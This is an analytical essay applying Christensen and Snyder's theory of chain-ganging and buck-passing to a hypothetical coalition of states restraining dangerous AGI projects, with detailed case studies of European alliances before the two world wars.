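# Chain-ganging and buck-passing among allies when AGI is seen as a decisive advantage

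## What chain-ganging and buck-passing are, and why they matter for restraining AGI

Chain-ganging and buck-passing are opposite mistakes that states can make when several of them face the same threat. A state chain-gangs when it supports an ally unconditionally, even in a fight the ally started recklessly, because it would be in danger too if the ally lost. A state passes the buck when it leaves others to stop the threat. The standard examples are the European powers, which chain-ganged before the First World War and passed the buck before the Second. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder proposed that allies tend to chain-gang when their leaders think attacking is easy and to pass the buck when their leaders think defending is easy.

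Governments could face the same choice over AI. Suppose several states have agreed to stop dangerous projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A rival outside the agreement seems to be getting close, and one member wants to strike the rival's data centers now. The other members must decide whether to follow it or leave it to act alone. If they follow, one government's reading of ambiguous intelligence could lead to a war between nuclear powers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on alternatives to an AI race, describes a state that considers firing missiles at a data center and so risks nuclear escalation. But if every member expects another to deal with the rival, the rival may finish building AGI.

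A government might contemplate such a strike if it expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading AI power might reassure the others, uses a similar definition and notes that adversaries may be tempted into preventive conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a stronger claim by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have powers that "humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Nobody knows whether a lead in AI could provide anything of the kind, but a government that expects a rival to become unbeatable next year will act on that expectation, whether or not it is right.

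A restraint coalition is a group of states that agree to prevent or halt a dangerous AGI project by sanctions, sabotage or force. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) sketch one led by the United States and China. It would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against holdouts, and would disrupt their projects if needed. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Disrupting projects is the measure most likely to split a coalition, because a strike is much harder to divide among members than sanctions, which they can tighten gradually and whose cost they can share.

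No published study appears to have applied Christensen and Snyder's argument to AGI. Applying it is an inference from a theory about armies and frontiers, and the inference may fail where AI projects differ from them.

### One theory, two opposite errors

The argument starts from neorealism, which Kenneth Waltz set out in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. Neorealists explain the broad pattern of war and peace by the structure of the international system, and leave the character of leaders and regimes to other theories. The system is always anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states to protect them, but its polarity, the number of great powers, changes. A system with two great powers is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar.

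Anarchy pushes states to balance, by arming or allying against whoever threatens to dominate them. Waltz thought that balancing goes wrong in two ways when there are several great powers. One is that allies of roughly equal strength depend on one another for survival, so none can restrain a reckless partner by threatening to sit out the war. The partner knows that its defeat would cripple its allies' security. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz concluded that in a crisis "the weaker or the more adventurous party" tends to set policy for its whole side. His example was 1914, when Germany felt it had to march if Austria-Hungary did.

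The opposite failure is neglect. When there are several powers, Waltz wrote, "dangers are diffused, responsibilities unclear", and each government can hope that another will act first. Christensen and Snyder give two motives for holding back. A state may want to avoid the burden of acting, or it may expect to come out stronger if it stands aside while the others weaken each other, as some British and French leaders hoped Germany and Russia would in the 1930s. Meanwhile, the aggressor defeats its opponents one at a time.

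(Bipolarity, in Waltz's view, largely spares the great powers both errors. A superpower does not need its allies in order to survive, and it cannot expect small allies to hold off the other superpower for it.)

This is enough for Waltz's own purpose, which was to show that systems of many powers are less stable than systems of two. He needed to show only that they break down somehow, and he compared his theory to a theory of markets, which does not require a theory of the individual firm. But it is a problem for anyone asking what a particular state will do or should do. Christensen and Snyder complained that one can sometimes deduce both a foreign policy and its opposite from Waltz's premises. Multipolarity can explain why France clings to Russia, but also why France leaves Russia to fight alone. A warning against doing both too much and too little doesn't help a foreign minister decide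 what to do. Christensen and Snyder also found a problem within the theory. Waltz held that states learn prudent conduct from what the system rewards and punishes, but if the system selects for two opposite kinds of conduct, it is hard to say what states have learned.

The same gap would matter to anyone designing a restraint coalition. A designer who expects chain-ganging would want vetoes, consultation rules and exits, so that one impatient member cannot drag in the rest. One who expects buck-passing would want automatic commitments and a named state responsible for each task. These remedies work against each other, because a buck-passer can use a veto to avoid acting, and a reckless member can use automatic commitments to drag in its allies.

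### What each ally is afraid of

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Glenn Snyder (1984; not the Snyder who wrote with Christensen) looked at the choice from inside an alliance, where a state has two fears. He credited the pair to Michael Mandelbaum, who wrote about them in 1981. Entrapment is being dragged into an unwanted conflict by an ally's quarrel, and abandonment is needing help that allies fail to provide. A state gets entrapped when it chain-gangs, and the state at the front gets abandoned when its allies pass the buck.

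Protecting against one fear exposes a state to the other. A firm promise keeps an ally loyal, but an ally that feels sure of support may become more intransigent and aggressive. A weak, ambiguous promise gives the state bargaining power over its ally, which now has to worry about going too far, but it may also push the ally away. With an adversary, by contrast, a firm and explicit commitment gives the state leverage. So a government choosing its words has to restrain its ally without alienating it, and deter its opponent without provoking it. Snyder thought a mixed strategy could do better than pure firmness or pure restraint, but could also do worse, especially in conditions like those of 1914.

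In a restraint coalition, different members would probably have the two fears. The government that wants to strike fears that the others will leave it to face retaliation alone, while the reluctant government fears retaliation for a decision it never made. A public pledge to back any member's strike would be the strongest possible warning to a would-be AGI builder, but it would also most strongly encourage the most impatient member to strike.

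RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have not found a single case of American entrapment in war, in the strict sense of fighting for an ally that took risks because an American commitment had emboldened it. Washington has allied with states it considered risky, but it attached conditions to its promises to limit the risk. This is decent evidence that careful drafting helps, but weaker evidence about a coalition of near-equals, because the United States has mostly been far stronger than its allies and could refuse them without serious consequences. Snyder argued that the dilemma is more severe in multipolar alliances, where refusing an ally does more harm. Conditions also don't remove every pull toward war, since leaders may join a fight they would rather avoid because they fear losing credibility. The Strategist's *How allies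 pull the US toward nuclear conflict* describes how the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 exposed the limits of commitments that the United States had deliberately kept vague to avoid a war started by Taipei.

Allies can also do more than follow or desert. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that weaker allies in crises act as conflict managers by coordinating options with the stronger partner, seeking international help, and offering the adversary inducements to return to talks. A reluctant member of a restraint coalition could, if it had time, try all of this.

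### The security dilemma and the ease of attack

How much time a state has is close to central in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough to do that also threatened other countries' coasts, trade and colonies. This can produce an arms race even if no state is aggressive.

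Robert Jervis used a game to show what drives it. In the Stag Hunt, hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit. Write C for cooperating (staying) and D for defecting (chasing the rabbit), with a hunter's own move first. Each hunter then ranks the outcomes

CC > DC > DD > CD.

Every hunter likes the joint hunt best. It can still fail, because a hunter who doubts his neighbors will leave before they do to avoid the worst outcome, CD, in which he waits at his post and gets nothing. In the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting while the partner cooperates (DC) ranks first, so defecting is the better choice even against a trusted partner. Jervis claims that the fear of CD, of cooperating and being exploited, drives the security dilemma more than anything else does.

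States differ, though, in how much CD would harm them, and this matters a good deal for alliances. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting at the first ambiguous sign of menace. In game theory terms, this makes the moves sequential rather than simultaneous. Jervis contrasted Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, so it favored a loose system for managing disputes in Europe. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already be in grave danger by then, so it wanted a tighter system that regulated most disputes.

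His other example comes close to the AGI case. When American officials debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters disagreed: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two sides disagreed mainly about how much harm CD would do. People who argue today about whether an AGI lead would be decisive are, in effect, arguing about the same thing.

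For war in general, how harmful CD is depends heavily on the offense-defense balance. Jervis said that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its opponent spends on forces that could attack. If it must spend more, arms races are more likely. The second is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. If striking first is better, a crisis is more likely to turn into war.

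When offense has the advantage, wars tend to be quick and to benefit the winner. States therefore stay heavily armed and infer hostile intent from little evidence. They also have to recruit allies before a war, because they will have no time to bargain once it starts. When defense has the advantage, these pressures reverse. Wars drag on, weak states can hold off stronger ones, and a state that fears attack can prepare for it without threatening anyone.

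### How a belief becomes an alliance policy

Barry Posen, who studied military doctrine, had noted in a single paragraph in 1984 that this could explain why states that bound themselves tightly to their allies in the 1910s left them to fend for themselves in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder developed the idea into a theory by adding Jervis's variable to Waltz's.

Leaders who believe that conquest is quick expect an ally under attack to fall within weeks unless help is immediate and effective, so help that waits for a cabinet debate or a full mobilization would arrive too late. Losing the ally would wreck the balance of power and leave the leaders facing a stronger enemy with fewer friends, so they commit in advance and without conditions, which could delay their help. When war comes, they fight all-out from the first day. The ally can therefore start a war confident that they will join it.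 The leaders may see that the ally is reckless, but they cannot credibly threaten to stay out, because staying out would hurt them too much.

If the same leaders believe that conquest is slow, the frontline state, the one that meets the threat first, seems able to hold on its own, or at least to hold for a long time. Early help then seems unnecessary, and sending it would mean using their own resources in someone else's stalemate. Even if the aggressor wins, the leaders expect the effort to exhaust it, so they would face a weakened enemy with their own forces intact. Waiting therefore seems acceptable whether or not the frontline state holds. A government may also settle for limited liability, contributing as little as possible and deciding late whether to give more.

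Either course can make sense given the belief behind it. Buck-passing leads to disaster when that belief is wrong and the front collapses, or when every government reasons the same way and none reinforces the front. Chain-ganging can lead to disaster even when the belief behind it is right, because commitments that each ally needed for its own protection can spread a local quarrel to the whole system.

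The argument for buck-passing applies least well to AGI where it assumes that the winner will be exhausted. Waiting could look safe in the 1930s partly because an army that fought its way across a continent would be worn down. A state that completed an AGI project might be stronger than it had ever been. If leaders expected this, the case for standing aside would depend entirely on the hope that another state would stop the project in time.

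Christensen and Snyder summarize the theory in a two-by-two figure that combines polarity with whether states perceive a defensive or an offensive advantage. Under multipolarity, a perceived defensive advantage leads to buck-passing and a perceived offensive advantage leads to chain-ganging. Under bipolarity, both cells read "neither". The perceived advantage therefore matters in this scheme only when there are three or more great powers, so anyone applying it to AI has to count the great powers first. But it is not obvious what makes a state a great power in AI. Having a frontier laboratory might be enough, and controlling one step in the supply of chips might also count. A coalition can look bipolar or multipolar depending on which criteria are used.

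Christensen and Snyder also attach a geographical condition to their result, which they claim "at least under the checkerboard geographical conditions" of Europe before the world wars. On a checkerboard, a state's neighbors are its enemies and its enemy's neighbor is its friend, as with France and Russia, which had Germany between them. Such an ally helps mainly by opening a second front. The enemy has to choose which side to deal with first, so each ally has reason to ask whether the enemy will attack the other first. Nothing in AI maps neatly onto this. A data center has a physical location, but a lead in AI does not advance across a border, and the state that "meets it first" might be the closest competitor, the nearest neighbor, or no particular state. Christensen and Snyder also called their predictions "determinate" only with all other factors held constant, and expected them to be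 probabilistic in the real world.

The last condition is the strangest, because the theory depends on what leaders believe about military technology, and Christensen and Snyder say those beliefs were almost exactly wrong in both founding cases. Leaders expected quick victories in 1914, when defense had the advantage, and long stalemates in the late 1930s, when conditions favored the attacker much more. Technology alone therefore can't predict alliances. The theory also has to explain where leaders' beliefs come from, and Christensen and Snyder offer two explanations.

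One source of misperception is the last major war. Nineteenth-century European wars had often been short and decisive, so most people before 1914 expected offensives to succeed. After four years of trench warfare, most people expected them to fail. The other source is the degree of civilian control over the military. Armed forces left to themselves favor offensive strategies, and civilians controlled them much more firmly in the 1930s than in the 1910s. But Christensen and Snyder add that civilians may have developed their own bias, a "cult of the defensive" that supplied strategic excuses for buck-passing. This weakens their argument more than they acknowledge, because if governments believed in the defense partly because they wanted to stay out, the wish to pass the buck came first and the belief explains less than it seems to. They say that identifying the sources of misperception is not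 their main purpose, and either source gives the prediction they need for the two world wars.

Neither source offers much guidance for AGI. No state has fought a war over an AGI project, so leaders would have to draw lessons from other contests. A leader thinking of the first atomic bomb may conclude that a lead is final, while one thinking of the long nuclear stalemate that followed may conclude that rivals catch up and that there is time to wait. Civilian control of the armed forces may also matter less if the people best able to judge how close a project is to AGI work for the companies building it. The closest precedent is probably the hydrogen bomb debate. Before either superpower had built the weapon, the two camps disagreed about whether a country could survive coming second.

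## Europe in 1914: allies who would not stand aside

The First World War began as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb gunman killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne. Austria blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later. Russia mobilized in support of Serbia, calling up its reservists and moving its armies toward the frontier. Germany then declared war on Russia and on Russia's ally France, and Britain joined when German troops entered Belgium. About a week after Austria's declaration, five of Europe's great powers were at war.

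The allies' treaties don't explain very well why they would not stand aside. Germany had promised in 1879 to help Austria if Russia attacked it. But according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck made clear in the 1880s that the promise held only if Austria had cleared its actions with Berlin and the Russian attack was unprovoked. He didn't want Austria to steer Germany into a war. France and Russia had a much more automatic arrangement. Under their military convention of 1892, which became a treaty in 1894, if any member of the opposing alliance mobilized, both would mobilize all their forces "immediately and simultaneously", without having to consult first. France would send 1.3 million men against Germany, and Russia would send 700,000 or 800,000.

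Yet this treaty was already in force in 1909, when France gave Russia hardly any support in a crisis, and in 1911, when Russia did the same to France. It was still in force in November 1912, when Austria mobilized part of its army. On a literal reading, the treaty then required France and Russia to mobilize all their forces, but they did not. Since the text stayed the same, something else must explain why the allies behaved so differently in 1914. Christensen and Snyder attribute the change to a growing belief that an attack could succeed quickly, and they look for that belief in each capital in turn.

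### Germany: a war in the east that had to start in the west

German planners expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, who led the General Staff until 1888, planned to hold a defensive line against France and make a limited attack on Russia. If the French decided not to assault strong German positions, the war could stay in the east. His later successor Alfred von Schlieffen rejected this plan because he thought the French would break through fairly easily once most of the German army had gone east.

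Schlieffen's own plan, from December 1905, was to attack France first. In Oliver Stein's account (*Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, 1914-1918-online), German armies would go around the French fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization, and then turn on Russia. Nobody worked out the eastern half of the plan in detail.

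Schlieffen understood that firepower favored entrenched defenders and that railways helped a country protect its own territory. But he thought an attacker could go around trenches, and that a country in the middle of the continent could use its railways to beat its enemies one at a time while Russia was still slowly mobilizing. So he believed attacking could work for one country with a particular position and timetable, not that it was generally easy. Christensen and Snyder think German strategy owed even more to fear, because Schlieffen and his successors greatly exaggerated what a French offensive could do to Germany.

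The plan meant that a war over the Balkans would immediately involve France. It also made Germany more dependent on Austria, because most of the German army would be in the west in the first weeks, leaving few German troops to face Russia. Germany therefore needed a strong Austrian army in the east and had to take risks to keep Austria strong.

German diplomats had meanwhile come to fear losing Austria. In a Balkan crisis of 1913, Germany declined to back Austria, which had to give way. *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (Roads to the Great War, 2023) cites the historian G.J. Meyer on Berlin's conclusion that "never again must Vienna have reason to doubt" the value of the alliance. In July 1914 Germany gave Austria the promise of support that historians call the "blank check". *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) points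 out that this left Austria with less incentive to seek a political settlement with Serbia. Bismarck had preserved that incentive by requiring Austria to clear its moves with Berlin.

### France and Russia: from tepid support to full commitment

In 1909 Germany forced Russia to abandon Serbia in a dispute over Austria's annexation of Bosnia-Herzegovina, and France did very little to help Russia, its ally. Two years later France and Germany confronted each other over Morocco, and Russia was just as unhelpful. After the Moroccan crisis, French leaders believed that war with Germany was close to inevitable. They now worried less about having to fight for Russia's interests in the Balkans than about having to fight Germany without Russia. Some French officials even preferred that the war start in the Balkans, because then Russia would certainly take part.

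This showed in November 1912, when Serbia and its neighbors had just defeated the Ottoman Empire and Austria mobilized part of its army to limit Serbia's gains. The Russians took a few precautions, such as keeping a year's conscripts in uniform after their discharge date. They thought Germany was holding Austria back, and an emergency review had found their military stocks too low for a war. The French seem to have been keener on Russian military measures than the Russians were. Raymond Poincaré, then France's premier, told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". His war minister, Alexandre Millerand, complained to the Russian military attaché about Russia's weak response and added that "we are ready".

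French doctrine increasingly called for taking the offensive at any price, and French officers expected the first battles to be decisive. In March 1910 the French attaché in Berlin, Lieutenant Colonel Pellé, wrote that the armies on the frontier would very probably decide the campaign by the twentieth or thirtieth day after mobilization. If so, Russian help that arrived in the second month would be useless. France therefore pressed Russia to invade East Prussia as early as possible and offered to pay for the railways this required.

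That fits the theory, but Christensen and Snyder say French policy changed mainly because of a belief that war was nearly inevitable. Their theory concerns beliefs about how fast an attack will succeed, not whether war will come. Pellé wrote his estimate before the Moroccan crisis, so at least one well-placed officer expected a war to be decided quickly while France was still keeping its distance from Russian quarrels. A much simpler account, that a government expecting war soon tries harder to please its ally, would explain the French record about as well.

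The Russian evidence is better because it shows the change in military expectations more clearly. In 1910 the Russian General Staff thought that Germany would throw its main force against Russia in a war over the Balkans. Yet the Russians resisted a tight alliance with France, which self-protection should have made them eager for. They thought that Germany might well attack France first if the war arose from a Franco-German dispute, but that a hasty Russian offensive would then be unnecessary and ruinous. The Russian attaché in Berlin told Pellé that his army could succeed only once it had finished mobilizing, about two weeks after the French, and cited Napoleon's principle of acting with all one's forces together. Pellé answered that for two allied armies the principle meant striking when their combined effect would be greatest, even if one of them was not complete.

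After about 1911, Russian planners came around to Pellé's view. They thought that Germany would almost certainly attack France first, and that the French and German offensives would collide and produce a quick decision. Their planning documents began to describe an immediate French rout, followed by a separate peace that would leave Germany free to turn east. General N. A. Kliuev wanted Russia to attack early to stop Germany from defeating France and then moving its forces against Russia.

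In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilized and before the attacking units' supply trains were ready. Germany moved two army corps from the west to meet the invasion, which may have helped the French slightly at the battle of the Marne. At Tannenberg, the Germans surrounded and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men.

Russia held back when it expected to be attacked first, and committed itself when it expected France to be. This is the best evidence in the case because it separates the theory from an obvious rival, which predicts that states seek allies when they think they are next on the aggressor's list and pass the buck when they think somebody else is. Some Russians proposed standing aside until Germany had exhausted itself in a slow, bloody victory. Their government refused because it feared that Germany might win quickly and with few losses. Christensen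 and Snyder also reject the common explanation that France bought the Russian offensive with railway loans, because Soviet historians who worked in the archives found that the loans had not determined Russian strategy.

Russia also had other reasons to attack, which David Morgan-Owen reviews in 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025). Russian Poland was open to invasion from several sides, and earlier plans had accepted a retreat to fortresses farther east. From 1911–12 the planners moved toward the offensive, partly because Poland was so hard to defend and partly to protect Russian interests in the Balkans. They ended up dividing the army, intending both to help France against Germany and to defeat Austria quickly. A Russia that cared only about rescuing France would presumably have sent more of its army to East Prussia. Fear for France explains the haste of the invasion of East Prussia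 better than it explains the Russian war plan as a whole.

### Britain: an ally that could wait

Britain saw the same armies and weapons but committed far less. British and French staff officers had secretly agreed that 100,000 to 120,000 British troops would fight beside the French, but the cabinet learned of this only in 1912 and the plans were not binding. When war came, Britain at first sent only about four divisions.

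Some British strategists shared the Russian fear of a quick French defeat. But Britain had the Channel, the strongest navy and the resources of an empire, so it could survive a German victory on the continent for longer than Russia could. Many ministers also expected the front to hold. David Lloyd George, then in charge of the treasury, predicted in February 1912 that a German offensive in France would stall and that modest British help would sustain French morale. A British field marshal later described some ministers as wanting to contribute "the smallest amount of money and the smallest number of men" that might eventually win. Lord Kitchener, who became war minister in 1914, hoped that Britain would have the strongest army when peace was negotiated. Britain decisively abandoned this limited commitment only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion and Russia seemed likely to drop out.

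This variation supports Christensen and Snyder because it occurred within a single crisis. A general mood of militarism, or a habit of honoring alliances, would have affected all the allies. Britain differed from the others in how quickly an ally's defeat would endanger it, which is the difference that matters in their theory.

Another reason for Britain's vagueness was that it wanted to restrain France and Russia as well as deter Germany. Zagare and Kilgour model this problem as a game with three players. A Challenger can make a demand on a Protégé, which either concedes or holds firm. If it holds firm, a Defender decides whether to support it. If the Defender does, the Challenger either backs down or fights. Otherwise the Protégé has to give in, and it may also leave the alliance. The Defender would rather let the Protégé lose the dispute than fight over it, but would rather fight than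 lose the Protégé as an ally.

Zagare and Kilgour find that a firm promise works for such a Defender only when the Protégé's threat to leave is highly credible. Otherwise the Defender does best to leave its intentions unclear, since this may deter the Challenger and also make the Protégé more careful. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, roughly followed this policy in April 1912, when he refused to promise France support in all circumstances but added that "we shall also certainly not bind ourselves to Germany not to assist France". Such ambiguity cannot deter a Challenger that prefers fighting to backing down in a confrontation, and Zagare and Kilgour think Germany was one in 1914. If they are right about British motives, Britain was cautious partly because it wanted to control its friends, and only partly because it was able to wait.

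### Did the allies drag each other in?

In *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, the political scientist Dominic Tierney (2011) argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of the First World War, the standard example. He draws on research into alliance restraint, or how states hold their allies back. Waltz thought that allies of roughly equal strength couldn't restrain one another, but he was wrong if they do so fairly often.

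Allies restrained or refused to back one another several times in the decades before 1914. Germany allied with Austria in 1879 partly to push it to settle its differences with Russia, and by 1881 all three were in a league together. France refused to back Russia in 1909, Russia refused to back France in 1911, and Germany refused to back Austria in 1913. None of these refusals destroyed an alliance. The crisis of 1912 also fits the theory poorly, because France came close to offering Russia a blank check of its own and Russia didn't use it. An ally's encouragement evidently doesn't produce a war unless some government wants to act on it.

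But after these refusals, governments that had let an ally down, or been let down themselves, became less willing to risk another. French leaders reacted to Russia's conduct in 1911 by tightening the alliance almost regardless of the consequences, and German leaders reacted to their own conduct in 1913 by resolving not to repeat it. So restraint in 1909 or 1913 doesn't show that restraint was still possible in July 1914, and may even help explain why it wasn't.

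In *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, also from 2011, Christensen and Snyder say that Tierney attributes to them a theory they do not hold, in which states become so tied to their allies that they lose their will and end up in wars they did not choose. They say they were trying to explain why wars in Europe spread across the continent, not why wars start.

This is mostly fair to what they wrote in 1990, which emphasizes how alliances turn local disputes into general ones. But the same article says that German dependence on Austria made an eastern war more likely to break out, and it describes the causes of the two world wars as essentially opposite, so a reader could reasonably take the argument as a claim about the wars' origins. The 2011 version is narrower and easier to defend.

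Tierney thinks the effect of alliances depends on whether their members are hawks or doves. This is largely persuasive, since a government that wants a war doesn't need an ally to drag it in, but it leaves open who gets to decide. In *Trading on Preconceptions*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) argue that the powers with the most trade to lose chose to make their alliances more credible. Those firm commitments let less cautious partners in eastern Europe, which had much less to lose from fighting, make the decisions. A coalition against dangerous AGI projects could make the same mistake if its members differed in how much retaliation would hurt them.

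### Did anyone expect a short war?

The older view is that European leaders in 1914 expected quick victories. Van Evera (1984), one of Christensen and Snyder's sources, collected statements by German officers praising attack. Schlieffen said, "Attack is the best defense", and August von Keim, who founded a lobby for a bigger army, called the offensive the only way to be sure of victory.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that newer evidence contradicts this picture. In his account, German leaders started the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He argues that they had no bold plan for quick victory, did not misjudge modern warfare, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first.

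If all of this were true, Christensen and Snyder's account of Germany would mostly fail. Germany would have had its own reasons for war, and Austria's quarrel would have given it a good opportunity. Germany, the country that mattered most, would not have held the mistaken belief in the offensive that is central to their theory.

Most recent research supports Lieber's view of what the belligerents expected. Morgan-Owen finds no consensus in any of the belligerent countries that the war would be short. German staff officers had worried about a long war for more than thirty years and planned fast campaigns because they thought Germany would lose a slow one. The younger Moltke, who led the General Staff in 1914, dropped the invasion of the Netherlands from Schlieffen's plan so that Germany could go on importing goods through a neutral neighbor, which would have been pointless in a six-week war.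 The French commander, Joseph Joffre, did not expect his opening attacks to win the war either. He meant them to pin down German troops so that the Russians could advance in the east.

Other parts of Lieber's argument are less secure. Jack Snyder replied to him in 2008, in an exchange titled *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*, and historians of the German army have also kept more of the traditional account than Lieber does. Stein writes that Schlieffen was convinced he could defeat France within weeks, and that many in both the General Staff and the Prussian War Ministry expected a short war. When Moltke tried to stockpile supplies for a long war, the ministry blocked him because its officials thought a modern economy was so fragile that whichever side lost the early battles would give up. The historian Terence Zuber claimed in 1999 that there never was a Schlieffen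 Plan, but much of the profession rejected this. Stein concludes that German officers disagreed about how long the war would last but agreed that they had to begin it with a powerful offensive.

Lieber's claim that Germany wanted a general war is also hard to reconcile with the diplomacy of July 1914. According to Morgan-Owen, Germany aimed for much of the crisis at a local war between Austria and Serbia, and the outcome might have been different if Austria had moved faster.

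The dispute partly conflates the belief that the war would be short with the fear that a particular ally might collapse early. Christensen and Snyder's mechanism depends on the fear of collapse, which someone expecting a long war could also hold. A Russian general who expected years of fighting would still have wanted to invade East Prussia early if he thought France might collapse in the first month.

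A little algebra makes the condition clearer, although Christensen and Snyder don't use any. Let *p* be the probability that an ally falls before late help can reach it, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the extra cost of committing early. If early help would save the ally, committing early is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If losing an ally would be a hundred times as bad as fighting to save it, leaders have reason to fight whenever the chance of losing it is above 1 percent. So a possibility they can't dismiss is enough, even if they don't believe that attack is easy or that the ally will probably fall.

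This saves the theory from most of Lieber's evidence, but it also weakens the belief that the theory requires. Christensen and Snyder wrote that people in 1914 generally thought decisive quick victories quite feasible, a strong belief that historians can look for in the archives. A fear that one cannot rule out is much more common and much harder to test. If such a fear is enough to produce chain-ganging, governments facing a possible AGI breakthrough could chain-gang even if most of their advisers doubted that it would be decisive.

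### After the first move

Historians have not settled who was responsible for the war. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum writes that more than a century later "we cannot tell leaders what they should have done" to avoid it. The part of Christensen and Snyder's argument that holds up best concerns what governments do once a partner has acted, whatever its reasons, so it doesn't depend on who was responsible. In August 1914 Russia sent an unready army into East Prussia because France might fall, while Britain, which was safer, sent four divisions to France. Russia's decision is hard to explain by its ambitions alone.

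So the theory is little help in predicting whether a member of a restraint coalition would strike a rival's data centers. That would depend on how the member's leaders saw the rival and what they wanted. The theory is more useful for predicting how quickly the other members would join in afterward, and how much they would commit, if they thought the striking state might be defeated.

The allies' military plans also mattered. Roads to the Great War quotes the historian James Joll, who says the general staffs' decisions had left civilian ministers with less freedom in a crisis than they realized. In Germany, Stein notes, the political leadership had explicitly approved the generals' operational planning. Until 1913 the General Staff kept an alternative plan for sending the main German force east against Russia. Moltke cancelled it that year, so when Russia mobilized in the summer of 1914, Germany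 had no plan for fighting Russia without attacking France first.

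## Europe in 1938–1940: powers that left the fighting to others

Twenty years after the First World War, Germany was again trying to dominate Europe. Britain, France and Russia, now the Soviet Union, again had good reason to stop it together, but they did not. Adolf Hitler annexed Austria in March 1938 and then demanded the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia with many ethnic German inhabitants. At Munich that September, Britain and France agreed to let him have it, although France was Czechoslovakia's ally. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Britain and France then promised to defend Poland, and they declared war when Germany invaded it in September, but they did very little fighting while Poland fell. The Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in August, and it was still staying out of the war against Germany when France surrendered in June 1940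 after a six-week campaign.

Christensen and Snyder attribute the change from 1914 to memories of the trenches, which made each government more willing to let others fight Germany first. Hitler took advantage of this by picking isolated victims and beating them one at a time, whereas Schlieffen had planned to defeat France and Russia in a single war. Hitler's approach didn't require him to believe that attacking was easy in general. Even he expected only a limited victory from the tank attack through the Ardennes in May 1940, and many of his generals were more pessimistic. Each conquest also added resources for later ones. By 1941, 40 percent of German steel came from outside the country's 1937 borders.

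A belief in strong defenses is not dangerous if everyone shares it. In the late 1880s, according to Christensen and Snyder, each of Germany's opponents looked impregnable on its own, and Germany attacked none of them. In the late 1930s, the states defending the status quo had more faith in defense than the aggressor did. They were therefore reluctant to attack Germany from behind while it was fighting elsewhere, and Hitler was willing to risk attacking.

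### Stalin planned to enter last

Joseph Stalin said in 1925 that if war came, the Soviet Union would have to act, "but we shall be the last to do so", to tip the scales. This plan made sense if Germany fought the western powers first and they could hold out, as Stalin believed they could. In a speech of March 1939 he called the democracies "unquestionably stronger" than Germany, economically and militarily, and warned that his country would not pull other people's chestnuts out of the fire. One of his generals, D. G. Pavlov, had persuaded him after returning from the Spanish Civil War that massed tanks could not achieve a quick breakthrough.

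During the Munich crisis, Moscow promised to help Czechoslovakia if France did. Christensen and Snyder think this promise carried little risk for Stalin even if he meant it, so they consider historians' debate about his sincerity beside the point. The French army would have met the main German fortifications at once, while the Soviet Union had no border with Germany. Neutral Poland lay in between, and Romania's railways could carry only a few troops. The Soviet Union acted cautiously that autumn. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), report that Moscow mobilized more than forty divisions but kept this secret until September 25. It offered unconditional help on October 3, when German troops already held the Czechoslovak defenses.

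When France collapsed, Stalin was dismayed. "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" he asked the Politburo, according to the memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the country. Stalin had no obvious reason to fake surprise in front of his colleagues, and the surprise implies that he had been counting on France. (Khrushchev did have reasons to make Stalin look foolish, but what Stalin had done up to then fits the story.)

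Christensen and Snyder compare Stalin's position at the end of 1939 with Russia's at the end of 1913. In both cases a war with Germany was likely eventually, France would probably be attacked first, and Russia had reason to wait two or three years until its army was relatively stronger. Yet in 1914 Russia attacked at once to save France. They think Stalin would probably have done the same if he had known that Germany could beat France in a month. This is a guess about a very cautious man, but the two situations were similar enough to make the comparison a good one.

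### Britain kept its contribution small

British leaders called their policy limited liability. According to the official history, *The War in France and Flanders, 1939-1940*, this meant that Britain would avoid sending a large force to the continent. Rearmament would provide a field force of only five divisions, equipped to defend the empire, with no means of reinforcing them. The part-time Territorial Army would get only training equipment.

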